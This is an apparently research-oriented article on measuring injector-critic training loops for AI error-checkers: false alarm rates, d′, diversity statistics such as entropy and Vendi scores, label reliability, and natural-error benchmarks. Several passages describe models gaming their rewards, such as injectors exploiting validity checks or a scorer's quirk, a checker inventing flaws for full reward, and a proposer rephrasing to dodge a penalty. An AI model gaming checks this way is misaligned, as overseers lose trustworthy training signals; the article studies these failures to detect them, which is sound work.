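Audits are slow. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took around 50 minutes to review a typical piece of code, and at that pace, reviewing 200 flaws twice each would take over 330 hours. Short mathematical steps should be quicker to review, but most trainers will only be able to audit a few checkpoints.

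Logging the automatic check's results takes no extra work, so the trainer can plot the pass rate (the share of alterations that pass the check) beside the injector's win rate in every round, along with the audited share of real flaws where it is available. If the win rate rises while the audited share falls, the injector is probably exploiting the check. If the pass rate falls while the audited share holds steady, more of the injector's attempts are wasted, but the labels are still usable.

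### Catching more or flagging more

A critic can raise its catch rate by flagging everything. On DeltaBench, a benchmark of long solutions by reasoning models, Chen and colleagues found that the small model Llama-3.1-8B caught 95% of the flawed steps but also flagged 96.7% of the correct ones.

The catch rate H therefore needs the false alarm rate F beside it. There are three common ways to combine them:

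- Balanced accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, the shares of flawed and correct items that the critic gets right.
- The harmonic mean of the same two shares is 2H(1 − F) / (H + 1 − F). It drops sharply when either share is low.
- The sensitivity index is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

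d′ is based on a model in which the critic gives each item a suspicion score and flags any item above a threshold. The scores follow one bell curve for correct items and another for flawed ones, and d′ is the distance between the curves' centres. Lowering the threshold raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. A critic with an 84% catch rate and a 50% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 1, and so does one with a 50% catch rate and a 16% false-alarm rate. Both distinguish flawed items from correct ones equally well, but the first uses a lower threshold.

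Chen and colleagues reported the critic's accuracy separately for flawed and correct steps, which is enough to calculate d′. PRM800K is a large set of model-written solutions in which humans labeled each step.

| Benchmark | Critic | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Critic 0 | 74.2% | 32.2% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 1.11 |
| PRM800K | Critic 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 1.32 |
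| PRM800K | Critic 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 0 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 0.26 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 1 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 0.46 |
| DeltaBench | Critic 2 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 60.5% | 59.5% | 0.54 |

On both benchmarks, d′ rises in each round of training. The first rise is clearly larger than sampling error, but the second could be chance, given 1,341 steps of each kind on PRM800K and 771 on DeltaBench. Catch rate alone leads to the wrong conclusions. It is highest for critic 1 on PRM800K, which suggests that the second round undid most of the gain, and highest for critic 0 on DeltaBench, which suggests that training made the critic worse.

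The harmonic mean is also slightly misleading here. Critic 1 became better at discerning flaws in the first round, but the harmonic mean on PRM800K fell from 70.8% to 70.3% because the critic also became more likely to flag.

How readily a critic flags steps can depend on the dataset. Between critic 0 and critic 1, the share of all steps flagged rose from 53% to 63% on PRM800K but fell from 59% to 40% on DeltaBench. A false alarm rate measured on one kind of work may not hold for another, so the correct items used to measure it should come from the same source as the flawed ones.

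d′ can also change the ranking of different systems. Chen and colleagues note that two older process reward models did poorly on DeltaBench, with harmonic means of 14.3% and 41.3% against critic 2's 59.5%. But their d′ values are 0.83 and 0.67, both above critic 2's 0.54. The first model flagged nearly everything and the second flagged little, so much of their deficit may come from badly placed thresholds. The 0.83 deserves some scepticism. It depends on a miss rate of 1.2%, about nine steps, and at such extremes d′ relies heavily on the bell curves being the right shape. At exactly 0% or 100% it is infinite, which is why analysts often add half an item to each count. The raw rates should always accompany it.

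Training on mostly flawed examples can make a critic flag more without making it better at detecting flaws. Kong and colleagues trained a proof checker, then added difficult proofs, most of them invalid, to its training data. The checker's catch rate rose from 72.1% to 79.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 33.9% to 43.2%, and d′, which measures how well it separates valid from invalid proofs, stayed at 1.0. When they added correct proofs to restore the balance, the catch rate fell to 77.0% but d′ rose to 1.6. A trainer watching only the catch rate would have rejected this last change, even though it was the most useful one. The test had only 94 proofs, so these values are rough.

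### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Many critics write an explanation as well as a verdict. In the die problem, a critic might correctly reject the false average but explain that (1/3 + 1/6) / 2 is not 1/4. That explanation is wrong because the arithmetic is fine, but a critic rewarded only for its verdict still receives the full reward.

Even strong models often reject invalid proofs for inadequate reasons. Kong and colleagues scored each model twice on the same proofs, first on the verdict alone and then also requiring its explanation to match the experts' analysis. Under the stricter scoring, accuracy on invalid proofs fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of the model's correct rejections had inadequate reasons. The same model wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for trivial matters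 such as notation or conventional omissions. A critic that objects to such matters will sometimes do so in an invalid proof, and scoring the verdict alone counts that as a correct rejection.

Another model compared the explanations with the experts' notes, and people agreed with its grading 96.7% of the time, so grader error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, identified the same weakness in training. Their proof checker was rewarded for matching an expert's score, so it could invent problems in a flawed proof and still receive full reward. They trained a second model to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the reward. The second model's average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the checker's scoring accuracy did not change, so tracking scores alone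 would have missed the improvement. Because the second model both supplied the reward and measured the result, some of the rise may reflect the checker learning to write explanations that this model rates highly.

Because the trainer knows what the injector changed, reviewers can check whether each critique identifies that particular flaw. McAleese and colleagues had reviewers do this for bugs that a person had inserted. The trainer can then report a strict catch rate, which counts only critiques that identify the injected flaw. If the ordinary catch rate rises and the strict one doesn't, the extra catches are mostly luck. Reviewers should record other real errors separately so that they aren't counted as false alarms.

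A critic can also raise its strict catch rate by listing many possible problems. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques making more claims were more likely to include the inserted bug, and that models which invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The trainer therefore needs to count unfounded claims too. *RLAC* tracks a similar measure, the share of the critic's claimed errors that the checker rejects. This share had reached about 60% by round 16 for a critic that trained throughout, and had quickly reached about 81% for a critic that never trained. Both figures also depend on the generator, which was making fewer mistakes and so left fewer real ones to find. Running each saved critic on the same fixed set of work would remove that effect.

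## Measuring the variety of injected flaws

An injector can pass every validity check while writing nearly the same flaw each time. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) mentions such narrowing in a related loop, where a task generator's output became less varied over successive rounds. Detecting it requires counting the kinds of flaw in some way, but the die problem showed that people can reasonably disagree about whether two flaws are of the same kind. The available statistics differ in which flaws they treat as the same, so a trainer who watches only one can miss the narrowing.

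### Collecting comparable samples

An injector's flaws depend on its source material as well as its training. Geometry problems invite different mistakes from probability problems, so a new mix of problems can look like a change in the injector. Every checkpoint should therefore work on the same material:

1. Set aside about 100 correct solutions that the loop never trains on, and choose one step in each.
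2. Have every injector checkpoint, including the one from round 0 (before any games), alter each step eight times with the same prompt and sampling settings.
3. Run one unchanging validity check and keep the alterations that pass.
4. Draw the same number of valid flaws from each checkpoint.
5. Shuffle the flaws from all checkpoints together and label the type of each.
6. Compute the statistics, then compare them with round 0 and with natural errors on similar problems.

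*SWE-at-Scale* (2026), by Silin Chen, Zihan Zhang and colleagues, follows the first of these rules. The researchers trained a model to write bugs by reversing real bug fixes, then compared it with other bug writers by giving each method the same source file in the same state. When they sampled 200 times from each file, 88.27% of the usable bugs were still unique. Uniqueness is a weak test, because an injector that changes a different "less than" sign to "less than or equal to" each time never repeats a patch but writes only one kind of bug.

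Step 4 matters because pass rates change during training. At the pass rates of Chen and colleagues' injectors, 800 attempts would give 172 valid flaws from injector 0 and 269 from injector 2. If a type makes up 1% of the output, the smaller sample has an 18% chance of missing it and the larger one has a 7% chance, so the later injector would look slightly more varied just because its sample is larger.

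The validity check can also narrow the sample. If the solver routinely repairs arithmetic slips, the count excludes them, however often the injector writes them. Labelling a few dozen rejected alterations from each checkpoint would show whether this is happening.

In step 6, the comparison with round 0 shows whether the loop has narrowed the injector's range of flaws or whether it was narrow from the start. The comparison with natural errors shows the mix of flaws the critic will face in use, which is rarely even. High variety doesn't rule out the drift that Choi and colleagues observed.

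### Type shares and the effective number of types

The simplest statistic is the share of flaws that belong to each type. Entropy condenses the shares p₁, p₂ and so on into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is zero when every flaw has the same type, and it rises as the number of types grows and their frequencies become more even. Most people find its units hard to interpret, so it helps to report exp(H), the effective number of types. This is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

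With five types at 20% each, H is ln 5, or 1.609, and exp(H) is 5.0. With shares of 80, 5, 5, 5 and 5%, the calculation is

H = 0.8 × 0.223 + 4 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.778

and exp(H) is about 2.2. All five types are still there, but the mix is only slightly more varied than two equally common types.

| Shares of types A to E | Types present | exp(H) | 1 / largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
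| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| 5, 80, 5, 5, 5% | 5 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0, 0% | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The second and fourth rows have similar effective numbers but need different responses. In the second, the injector still occasionally writes every type, so training could make the rare ones more common again, whereas in the fourth, three types have disappeared. The raw count of types distinguishes these cases, but it treats a type that appears once in 200 flaws the same as one that appears 100 times.

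*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores that runs between these extremes. A setting called the order controls how much weight common items get. For the second row of the table, order 0 gives 5, order 0.5 gives 3.2, order 1 gives the usual Vendi Score of 2.2, and infinite order gives the 1.25 in the last column. The paper recommends a low order, between 0.1 and 0.5, for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication. An injector that comes to produce mostly one flaw shows up most clearly at infinite order, and one that stops producing rare flaws shows up at low orders.

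Cycling doesn't show up in any of these statistics. Between the second and third rows, the injector moves from 80% type A to 80% type B, but every statistic in the table stays the same. To detect it, the trainer has to compare the shares of each type directly. Half the sum of the absolute changes in share is 75% here, so three quarters of the output has moved to a different type.

Small samples make exp(H) noisy and, on average, too low. A sample of 200 flaws from the 80% mix gives an exp(H) anywhere between about 1.9 and 2.5, so a change from 2.2 to 2.4 is within sampling noise. The real uncertainty is larger because eight alterations of the same step are not independent. Resampling whole problems gives a more accurate range. The downward bias arises because samples miss rare types, which lowers H by roughly (K − 1) / 2n for K types and n flaws. With 20 types, exp(H) is about 17% too low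 for 50 flaws and about 5% too low for 200.

### How reliable the labels are

Calculating type shares requires a list of types. Chen and colleagues already had one: the five error types behind their injector's starting examples. Such a list makes it easy to track which of the original types survive, but it doesn't cover new kinds of flaws that the injector starts producing during training. The labeller therefore needs an "other" category, and someone should read the flaws assigned to it.

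Labelling mistakes tend to hide a collapse by making the flaws look more varied than they are. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, checked 750 Wikipedia sentences against the topics of the articles they came from and found that 17.9% did not match. Suppose a labeller sorting flaws into five types makes mistakes at a similar rate, 18%, and spreads them evenly over the other four types. The 80% mix would then appear to have 3.0 effective types instead of 2.2, and an injector that had collapsed to a single type would appear to have 2.1.

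Two people, or a person and a model, can label the same flaws to check the labels, but raw agreement is misleading when one type dominates. If 80% of flaws are one type and 5% each of four others, two labellers who assign types at random in those proportions agree 65% of the time. Agreement of 82% is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect. Consistent labelling mistakes matter less when comparing checkpoints, provided the same labeller, with the same instructions, labels the flaws from all of them at once.

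Labeling several features of each flaw separately avoids forcing it into a single category. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains groups of attackers that hide security weaknesses in code and defenders that look for them. It labels how each attack is concealed along six axes, and measures the difference between attackers by the number of axes on which their labels differ. An attacker that closely resembles its nearest peer gets a lower diversity score, and a periodic tournament uses that score along with win rates to decide which attacker to replace.

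For mathematics, the axes might include which step the injector changed, whether the arithmetic is correct, and which assumption fails. The miscount and the false average in the die problem would then differ on the first two axes but match on the third, because both treat the cases as equally likely. The weakness is that every axis counts equally, even those that make no difference to the critic.

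### What a list of types can leave out

*Hide and Seek with LLMs* contains one of the few published counts of error types in injected flaws. Its researchers defined two kinds of trivial error. In a result shift, the reasoning is correct and only the final answer differs from the reference. In explicit contamination, the reasoning includes a mistake or hint so plain that it reveals itself. They then sorted the flawed solutions of the three injectors compared earlier:

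- The injector trained against the critic wrote flaws that fell in neither class 92.6% of the time.
- The injector trained to fool a fixed scoring model produced self-revealing errors in 94.6% of its solutions.
- The injector trained by reinforcement learning without an opponent shifted the result in 31.9% of its solutions, some of which also contained self-revealing errors.

The test set appears to have had 94 problems, so 92.6% corresponds to 87 solutions. The rater-trained injector's share was at most 5.4%, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

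The scoring model's result is a good example of an injector narrowing its range of flaws to suit a quirk of its opponent. According to the paper, the scorer tended to favour solutions that include an admission of error or that start correctly and then go wrong, and the injector learned to write those. The injector's reward did not penalise flaws that a reader would spot at once.

The 92.6% shows that the adversarially trained injector avoided trivial flaws, as it was also instructed to do, but not that its remaining flaws were varied. "Neither" is a leftover category, so all 87 solutions could contain the same subtle trick. The effective number of types is misleading for this split because it measures how evenly flaws fall into the chosen categories, and an even split here means more trivial flaws. With only two categories, trivial and non-trivial, the adversarially trained injector scores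 1.3, while the one without an opponent scores close to the maximum of 2.0 because nearly half of its solutions were trivial. The counts also come from finished injectors, so they can't show whether any of the three produced more varied flaws earlier in training.

The one-line bugs that Wei and colleagues saw vary little in size, which a list of bug types might not show. They came from the simplest of three sets of instructions. The second set told the model to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable, and the third combined this with undoing selected changes from the project's history. The model trained with the third set did best on average across 1,231 real repair tasks.

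Wei and colleagues describe the one-line bugs as a collapse, but they publish no counts of edit size and compare prompts rather than rounds. One-line edits could also seem varied when classified by type, because a single line can contain a wrong constant, a wrong comparison or a missing check. The number of lines and files each bug changes is easy to log, and either count would have shown this narrowing without any labels.

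### Word overlap

Labeling flaws takes time, so many groups compute variety directly from the text, usually with Self-BLEU. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, scores a text by the words and short phrases it shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others and averages the results, so a lower score means more variety (*Evaluation of Text Generation*, 2020).

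Self-BLEU detects an injector that repeats itself nearly word for word, but it doesn't distinguish new flaws from new phrasings. "Average the two probabilities, which gives 1/4" and "each case is as likely as the other, so the answer is their mean" share few words but contain the same mistake. Self-BLEU can also score different flaws as similar. "The 3 doubles to 5" and "the 3 halves to 1.5" share most of their words, but the first is an arithmetic slip and the second misapplies the rule.

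An injector usually copies most of the step it alters, so two flaws in the same step overlap heavily whatever their type, while flaws in different problems overlap little. Self-BLEU on whole solutions therefore mainly measures the variety of the source problems. It is more informative when computed separately for each problem and only on the words the injector changed.

Length can distort text-based scores too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares several of these scores on news articles and summaries. One, the compression ratio, is the size of a collection of texts divided by its size after ordinary file compression. Repetitive text compresses better, so a high ratio suggests low variety. Full news articles had a ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles had 2.37, because longer texts have more room to repeat words. Scores based on the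 share of distinct words also depended strongly on length, while Self-BLEU depended on it much less.

An injector that learns to pad its flaws with extra explanation could seem to lose variety even though the flaws themselves haven't changed. The paper's remedy is to report average length beside every score and, where possible, cut all texts to the length of the shortest. Cutting a solution might remove its flaw, so comparing the passages the injector changed is safer than comparing the first hundred words.

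### Distances between meanings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The mean distance between all pairs of embeddings is a popular measure of variety. Two phrasings of the same idea are a small distance apart, so rewording a flaw adds little to the measure. However, the measure also changes little as new types of flaw are added beyond the first few.

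Suppose flaws of the same type are at distance 0 and flaws of different types are at distance 1. With k equally common types, the mean distance over all pairs is 1 − 1/k. An injector that goes from ten types to five loses half its variety, but the mean distance falls only from 0.90 to 0.80.

The Vendi score fixes this. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table K that gives the similarity of every pair among n items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. They divide K by n and compute its eigenvalues λᵢ, numbers that here add up to 1 and act like the shares of separate types. The score is

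Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When items are either identical or completely different, the score equals the effective number of types. Its advantage is that it also handles items that are partly alike: someone has to decide how similar two flaws are, but not whether they count as one kind or two. In a sample where half the flaws are the miscount from the die problem and half are the false average, a similarity of 0 gives eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 2.0. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75, and a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1.2.

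In practice an embedding model makes that decision, and a general-purpose one may rate two flaws as similar because both involve dice. To avoid this, the trainer can have a model describe each flaw in one sentence without the problem's details, such as "treats unequal cases as equally likely", and embed the descriptions instead. When Su and colleagues replaced an embedding model that captures meaning with one that responds to writing style, their diversity measures no longer tracked differences in meaning.

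Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled by varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were split among them and how much the categories differed. On real sentences, the Vendi score's ranking of the collections correlated with the true order at 0.77 on average. Graph entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, did best at 0.88. The researchers advise against mean pairwise distance, whose correlation on real text was about half that on simulated data. No measure responded to only one of the three kinds of change, so you can't tell from a falling Vendi score whether types have vanished, become rarer or grown more alike.

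These results are for Wikipedia topics, and nobody has run the same test on a few hundred mathematical errors. Friedman and Dieng note that the score's sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so quartering the error requires sixteen times as many flaws. The score's absolute value also means little when it is computed from ordinary embeddings, because texts on related subjects are never completely dissimilar. It is reasonable to compare checkpoints under one embedding model, but a score of 40 does not mean there are exactly 40 kinds of flaw.

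The remaining statistic, novelty, is the share of a round's flaws that lie farther than a chosen distance from every earlier flaw. It can be high when variety is low, as when an injector writes only one type of flaw per round but changes the type every time. An injector that repeats the same broad mix each round shows the opposite pattern. Novelty also tends to fall as the archive of earlier flaws grows, because a larger archive is more likely to contain a close match, so each comparison should use an archive of the same size. Comparing the latest round separately with the previous round and with much older ones can expose cycling, in which flaws differ from the previous round's but closely match some from several rounds back.

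### A change that word overlap did not register

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) tracks most of these statistics through five rounds of training. A proposer writes mathematics problems and a solver attempts them. Both start as copies of the same model, with either 4 or 8 billion parameters. The proposer's reward is highest when about half of the solver's ten attempts agree on an answer. The statistics describe problems rather than flaws, and the proposer can change subject freely, which an injector working from fixed solutions can't do.

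In the ordinary version of the loop, the largest changes came between rounds 1 and 2. Mean difficulty rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the larger. Despite its name, this measure appears to be the rate at which the solver's answers agree, so the problems were getting easier and moving away from the intended middle range. Over the same period, the share of the proposer's own answers that were correct fell from 75.6% to 38.1% with the smaller model and from 81.4% to 45.5% with the larger.

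Self-BLEU and novelty stayed flat throughout. Dineen and colleagues conclude that the proposer was recycling similar questions in a way these metrics did not detect. By contrast, they report that three other measures settled as early as difficulty did: the Vendi score, the randomness of the proposer's word choices, and epiplexity, an estimate of how much a fresh model can learn from the questions.

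Self-BLEU plausibly stayed flat because the proposer's reward already penalized questions whose wording overlapped too much, as measured by BLEU. The proposer could avoid this penalty by rephrasing. Any statistic becomes less reliable as a warning sign once it is part of the reward, so a trainer who rewards an injector for variety should measure variety in some other way.

The evidence for narrowing is less clear than the evidence that something changed, because problems can become easier and answers can be wrong without a loss of variety. The most direct figures are the Vendi scores of all questions pooled up to each round. In the table, "Dropout" is the remedy Dineen and colleagues tested, which bars the proposer from using a random quarter of its vocabulary in each batch.

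| Model and training | Round 1 | Rounds 1–2 | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 1–4 | Rounds 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary | 44.6 | 46.1 | 48.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| 4 billion, dropout | 61.5 | 63.9 | 68.6 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| 8 billion, ordinary | 40.0 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion, dropout | 51.1 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 57.2 |

Pooling rounds makes the Vendi score sensitive to novelty. Adding a second, equally varied round doubles the score if the two have nothing in common, but doesn't raise it if the second repeats the first. With the larger model, four more rounds of ordinary training added only 2.2 to the score, which is good evidence that flaws were being recycled. The smaller model's results fit less well with the paper's account, in which ordinary training levels off after two or three rounds while dropout keeps adding variety. Between rounds 3 and 5, the pooled score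 rose by 3.2 with ordinary training and by only 1.6 with dropout.

Dineen and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of training also shows the weakness of mean distance. After five rounds, the pooled Vendi score was about 35% higher with dropout than without it for both models. The mean distance between questions was only 4% to 6% higher, though this figure comes from a different embedding model and only the final round's questions. Self-BLEU was about half as high with dropout, so it can be useful for comparing training methods even though it did not change within a run.

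The timing may be the most useful finding for someone training an injector. If the main change happens in the first round, a comparison against round 1 or 2 won't show it. The round 0 sample has to be taken before any training in the loop, and it would be sensible to save several checkpoints during the first round.

### When narrowing does no harm

A working loop should somewhat reduce the variety of injected flaws. Once the critic reliably catches arithmetic slips, the injector gets no reward for writing them, so it moves to other flaws. Its effective number of types then falls because the critic has improved. But the number can also fall because the injector has got stuck on one type while the critic remains weak on the rest.

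The critic's catch rate on each flaw type separates the two cases. The trainer has to measure it on stored flaws, because the abandoned types have almost disappeared from the injector's new ones. If a type's share has dropped to 5%, a sample of 200 new flaws contains only about ten examples. The stored set, or flaw bank, needs valid flaws from one injector checkpoint, perhaps 50 of each type from round 0. With 50 flaws, the margin of error is about 14 points when the catch rate is near 50% and 8 points when it is near 90%.

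In this invented example, the effective number of types falls from 5.0 to 2.2 over five rounds.

| Type of flaw | Share in round 0 | Share in round 5 | Critic 0's catch rate | Critic 5's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 20% | 5% | 50% | 92% |
| Misread condition | 20% | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong formula | 20% | 5% | 50% | 88% |
| Missing case | 20% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Unequal cases treated as equal | 20% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

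Both catch rates come from the round 0 bank. The critic has mastered the first three types, so their decline is harmless. But the injector has also mostly stopped writing missing cases, even though they would fool the critic 52% of the time, against 40% for the type it writes most. The critic's progress can't explain that decline. The injector may have settled on one type too early, or missing cases may fail the validity check so often that they bring less reward per attempt. In either case the critic has a weakness that the loop no longer trains it to fix, and the simplest remedy is to add stored examples of missing cases to its training data.

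A high catch rate on old flaws can overstate the critic's skill, because an untrained injector wrote the arithmetic slips in round 0 and they may be easy to spot. A harder and fairer test is to ask the current injector to write arithmetic slips and run the critic on those. The critic can also get worse at catching old flaws as training continues, so the trainer should repeat the measurement at later checkpoints and track the false alarm rate.

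Results are easy to report by error type. *ExecuCritic* (2026), which uses a critic to help train a model that writes code, sorts the remaining errors on 250 problems into seven types. All seven became less common, and errors involving imports and programming interfaces fell the most, by 34% in relative terms. An average over all errors would not have shown where the critic helped most and least.

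Narrowing is most dangerous when the injector can make one type of flaw harder indefinitely. Besides the long multiplications mentioned earlier, Wei and colleagues imagine an injector that hides the same kind of bug under ever more layers of confusing code. In a table like the one above, that type's share would keep growing, the catch rate on newly written examples would stay in the middle range, and catch rates on the other types would stop improving.

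More variety does not always make training better. With the larger model, the strong version of vocabulary dropout, which barred 25% of the vocabulary, raised the solver's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4% to 43.8%. With the smaller model, it raised the pooled Vendi score by about the same proportion as with the larger one, but the solver's average fell from 38.3% to 36.5%. A milder version, which barred 15%, raised the smaller model's average to 39.3%. Dineen and colleagues suggest that the strong version removed too much of the vocabulary for the smaller model. The smaller model's proposer also gave correct answers less often with the strong version (31.9% of the time in the last round, against 37.7% without dropout), so some of the added variety was in problems with wrong answers.

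## Testing the critic on a fixed set of natural errors

A critic can drift, getting better at injected flaws but not at natural errors. To detect this, the trainer needs a test set that the training loop cannot change. The set should mix natural errors with correct work, and every critic checkpoint should judge the same items.

The trainer then compares the critic's catch rate over training on stored flaws from a single injector checkpoint with its catch rate on the natural errors, and reports the false alarm rate alongside each. If both catch rates rise, the critic's new skill carries over to ordinary mistakes. If the first keeps rising while the second levels off or falls, the critic is probably learning patterns specific to the injector. An outside test can also reveal other problems. Chen and colleagues noticed that their second round had failed when performance on ProcessBench fell.

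Injected errors can closely resemble natural ones and still fail as training data, so checking the resemblance isn't enough, even though it takes less work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* collected 100 multiplication traces in which a model had made an error, cut each one just before the error, and drew 10,000 candidate errors from the injector at that point. Nearly every natural error appeared among the candidates, often with high probability, but training on injected errors still didn't teach the models to correct themselves.

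### Building the set

The errors should come from asking models to solve problems correctly and keeping the attempts that go wrong. In mathematics, the final answer is a poor guide to which attempts contain mistakes. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read model-written solutions that reached the right answer. The experts found mistakes in 3.5% of these solutions for school-level problems and 51.8% for the hardest group of olympiad-level problems.

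People therefore have to read the solutions, and they often disagree. Zheng and colleagues had three experts label each solution, adding up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. Discarding these makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also removes some of the errors that are hardest to see.

For short programs, automatic tests can do the labelling. Choi and colleagues asked models to solve programming tasks and kept attempts that ran but failed at least one test. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b inject bugs instead. They considered it infeasible to collect natural model bugs at scale, because the origin of code is often unknown and many codebases are closed. Those obstacles are real for large software projects, but their own material was contest problems with test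 cases, where the simpler method of keeping failed attempts might have worked.

Correct solutions need to be chosen as carefully as flawed ones. If weak models wrote most of the flawed solutions and strong models wrote most of the correct ones, a critic can score well by recognising which model wrote each solution. ProcessBench has this problem in its school-level part, where one small model contributed 37 flawed solutions and 4 correct ones, while a large model from the same family contributed 2 flawed and 21 correct. Guessing the more common result for whichever model wrote each solution would correctly predict whether it contains an error about 68% of the time. The benchmark itself also requires critics to locate the error.

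A better design takes one correct and one flawed solution to each problem from the same model. Tests with injected errors are matched this way automatically, because every flawed item has a clean original. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), for instance, automatic reviewers read one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with planted errors. The researchers warn that their planted errors may not match the mix of errors that occurs naturally.

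Natural errors should come from several models, because models fail in different ways. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, sorted the mistakes of three reasoning models by type. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's mistakes but only 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's. It also matters whether the critic wrote the solution, since DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at criticising its own solutions than at criticising those of other models. The injector and critic often start from the same base model, so the set should include that model's mistakes as well as those of unrelated models.

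Giving every model the same problems keeps differences between models from being confused with differences between problems. In *OptArgus* (2026), 13 models each attempt the same 484 optimisation problems. The trainer should also leave the mix of error types as it is. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, leaves its error types unbalanced on the grounds that balancing them would misrepresent how the models fail.

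Finally, none of the test problems should appear in training, even with different solutions. Before training their own critic on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed every example that shared a problem with ProcessBench. In an injector-critic loop, the injector also should not be given correct solutions to the test problems.

### Three widely used benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested their critics on three benchmarks, which contain different kinds of natural error.

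| | PRM800K | ProcessBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2023 | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Source of the errors | One model | 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families | QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| Subject | Competition mathematics | School to olympiad mathematics | Mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning |
| What people labelled | Each step | The first wrong step | Each section of a long solution |
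| Test size | 90 complete solutions, plus others cut off at the first error | 3,400 solutions | 1,236 solutions |

PRM800K gives the weakest evidence about drift in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their critic and injector both learned their roles from PRM800K's training examples, so its test set closely resembles the data both models started from. ProcessBench is much larger and less similar to the training data. DeltaBench is the least similar, because its solutions average about 4,400 tokens and include false starts and self-checks, which the short solutions used in the loop mostly lack. He and colleagues built DeltaBench by using automatic checks to select solutions likely to contain errors, which people then labelled. Its correct items are therefore mostly sound sections of flawed solutions, and a false alarm rate measured on them may not hold for solutions that are correct throughout.

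Scores from different versions of the same benchmark are not comparable. The original ProcessBench task is to find the first wrong step in a whole solution, or report that there is none. Chen and colleagues show the critic one step and the work before it, and ask only whether that step is right, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 61.9 on the original task and 70.1 on theirs. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1 on the original and 56.2 on theirs, which is only slightly better than guessing.

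### Do errors from 2024 still represent current ones?

ProcessBench is still a standard test. *GPRM* (November 2026) uses it alongside PRMBench, a benchmark made by injecting errors into correct solutions. But o1-mini, a specialised reasoning model, already scored 87.9 when ProcessBench appeared, so the benchmark has little room left to separate strong critics. Some of the mistakes these critics still appear to make may be labelling errors, since Zheng and colleagues say some labels may be inaccurate, particularly on the olympiad problems.

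*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on newer errors. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours. A process reward model that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

Critics also changed places. On ProcessBench, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and Qwen2.5-14B scored 52.2, but on the new benchmark they scored 2.5 and 18.9. A trainer who used the older benchmark to choose between these two would have picked the worse critic of the newer models' work. (The ProcessBench scores come from eight votes per item, so the two sets of scores are not quite like for like.)

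The drop is partly due to harder problems and stricter grading, as well as newer models making subtler errors. The graders counted a step as wrong if it lacked sufficient justification. Comparing the three models within the new benchmark is fairer because they attempted the same problems. All three, acting as critics, found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver. This supports the idea that errors get harder to catch as models improve, though three models are a small sample, and newer ones have since replaced them.

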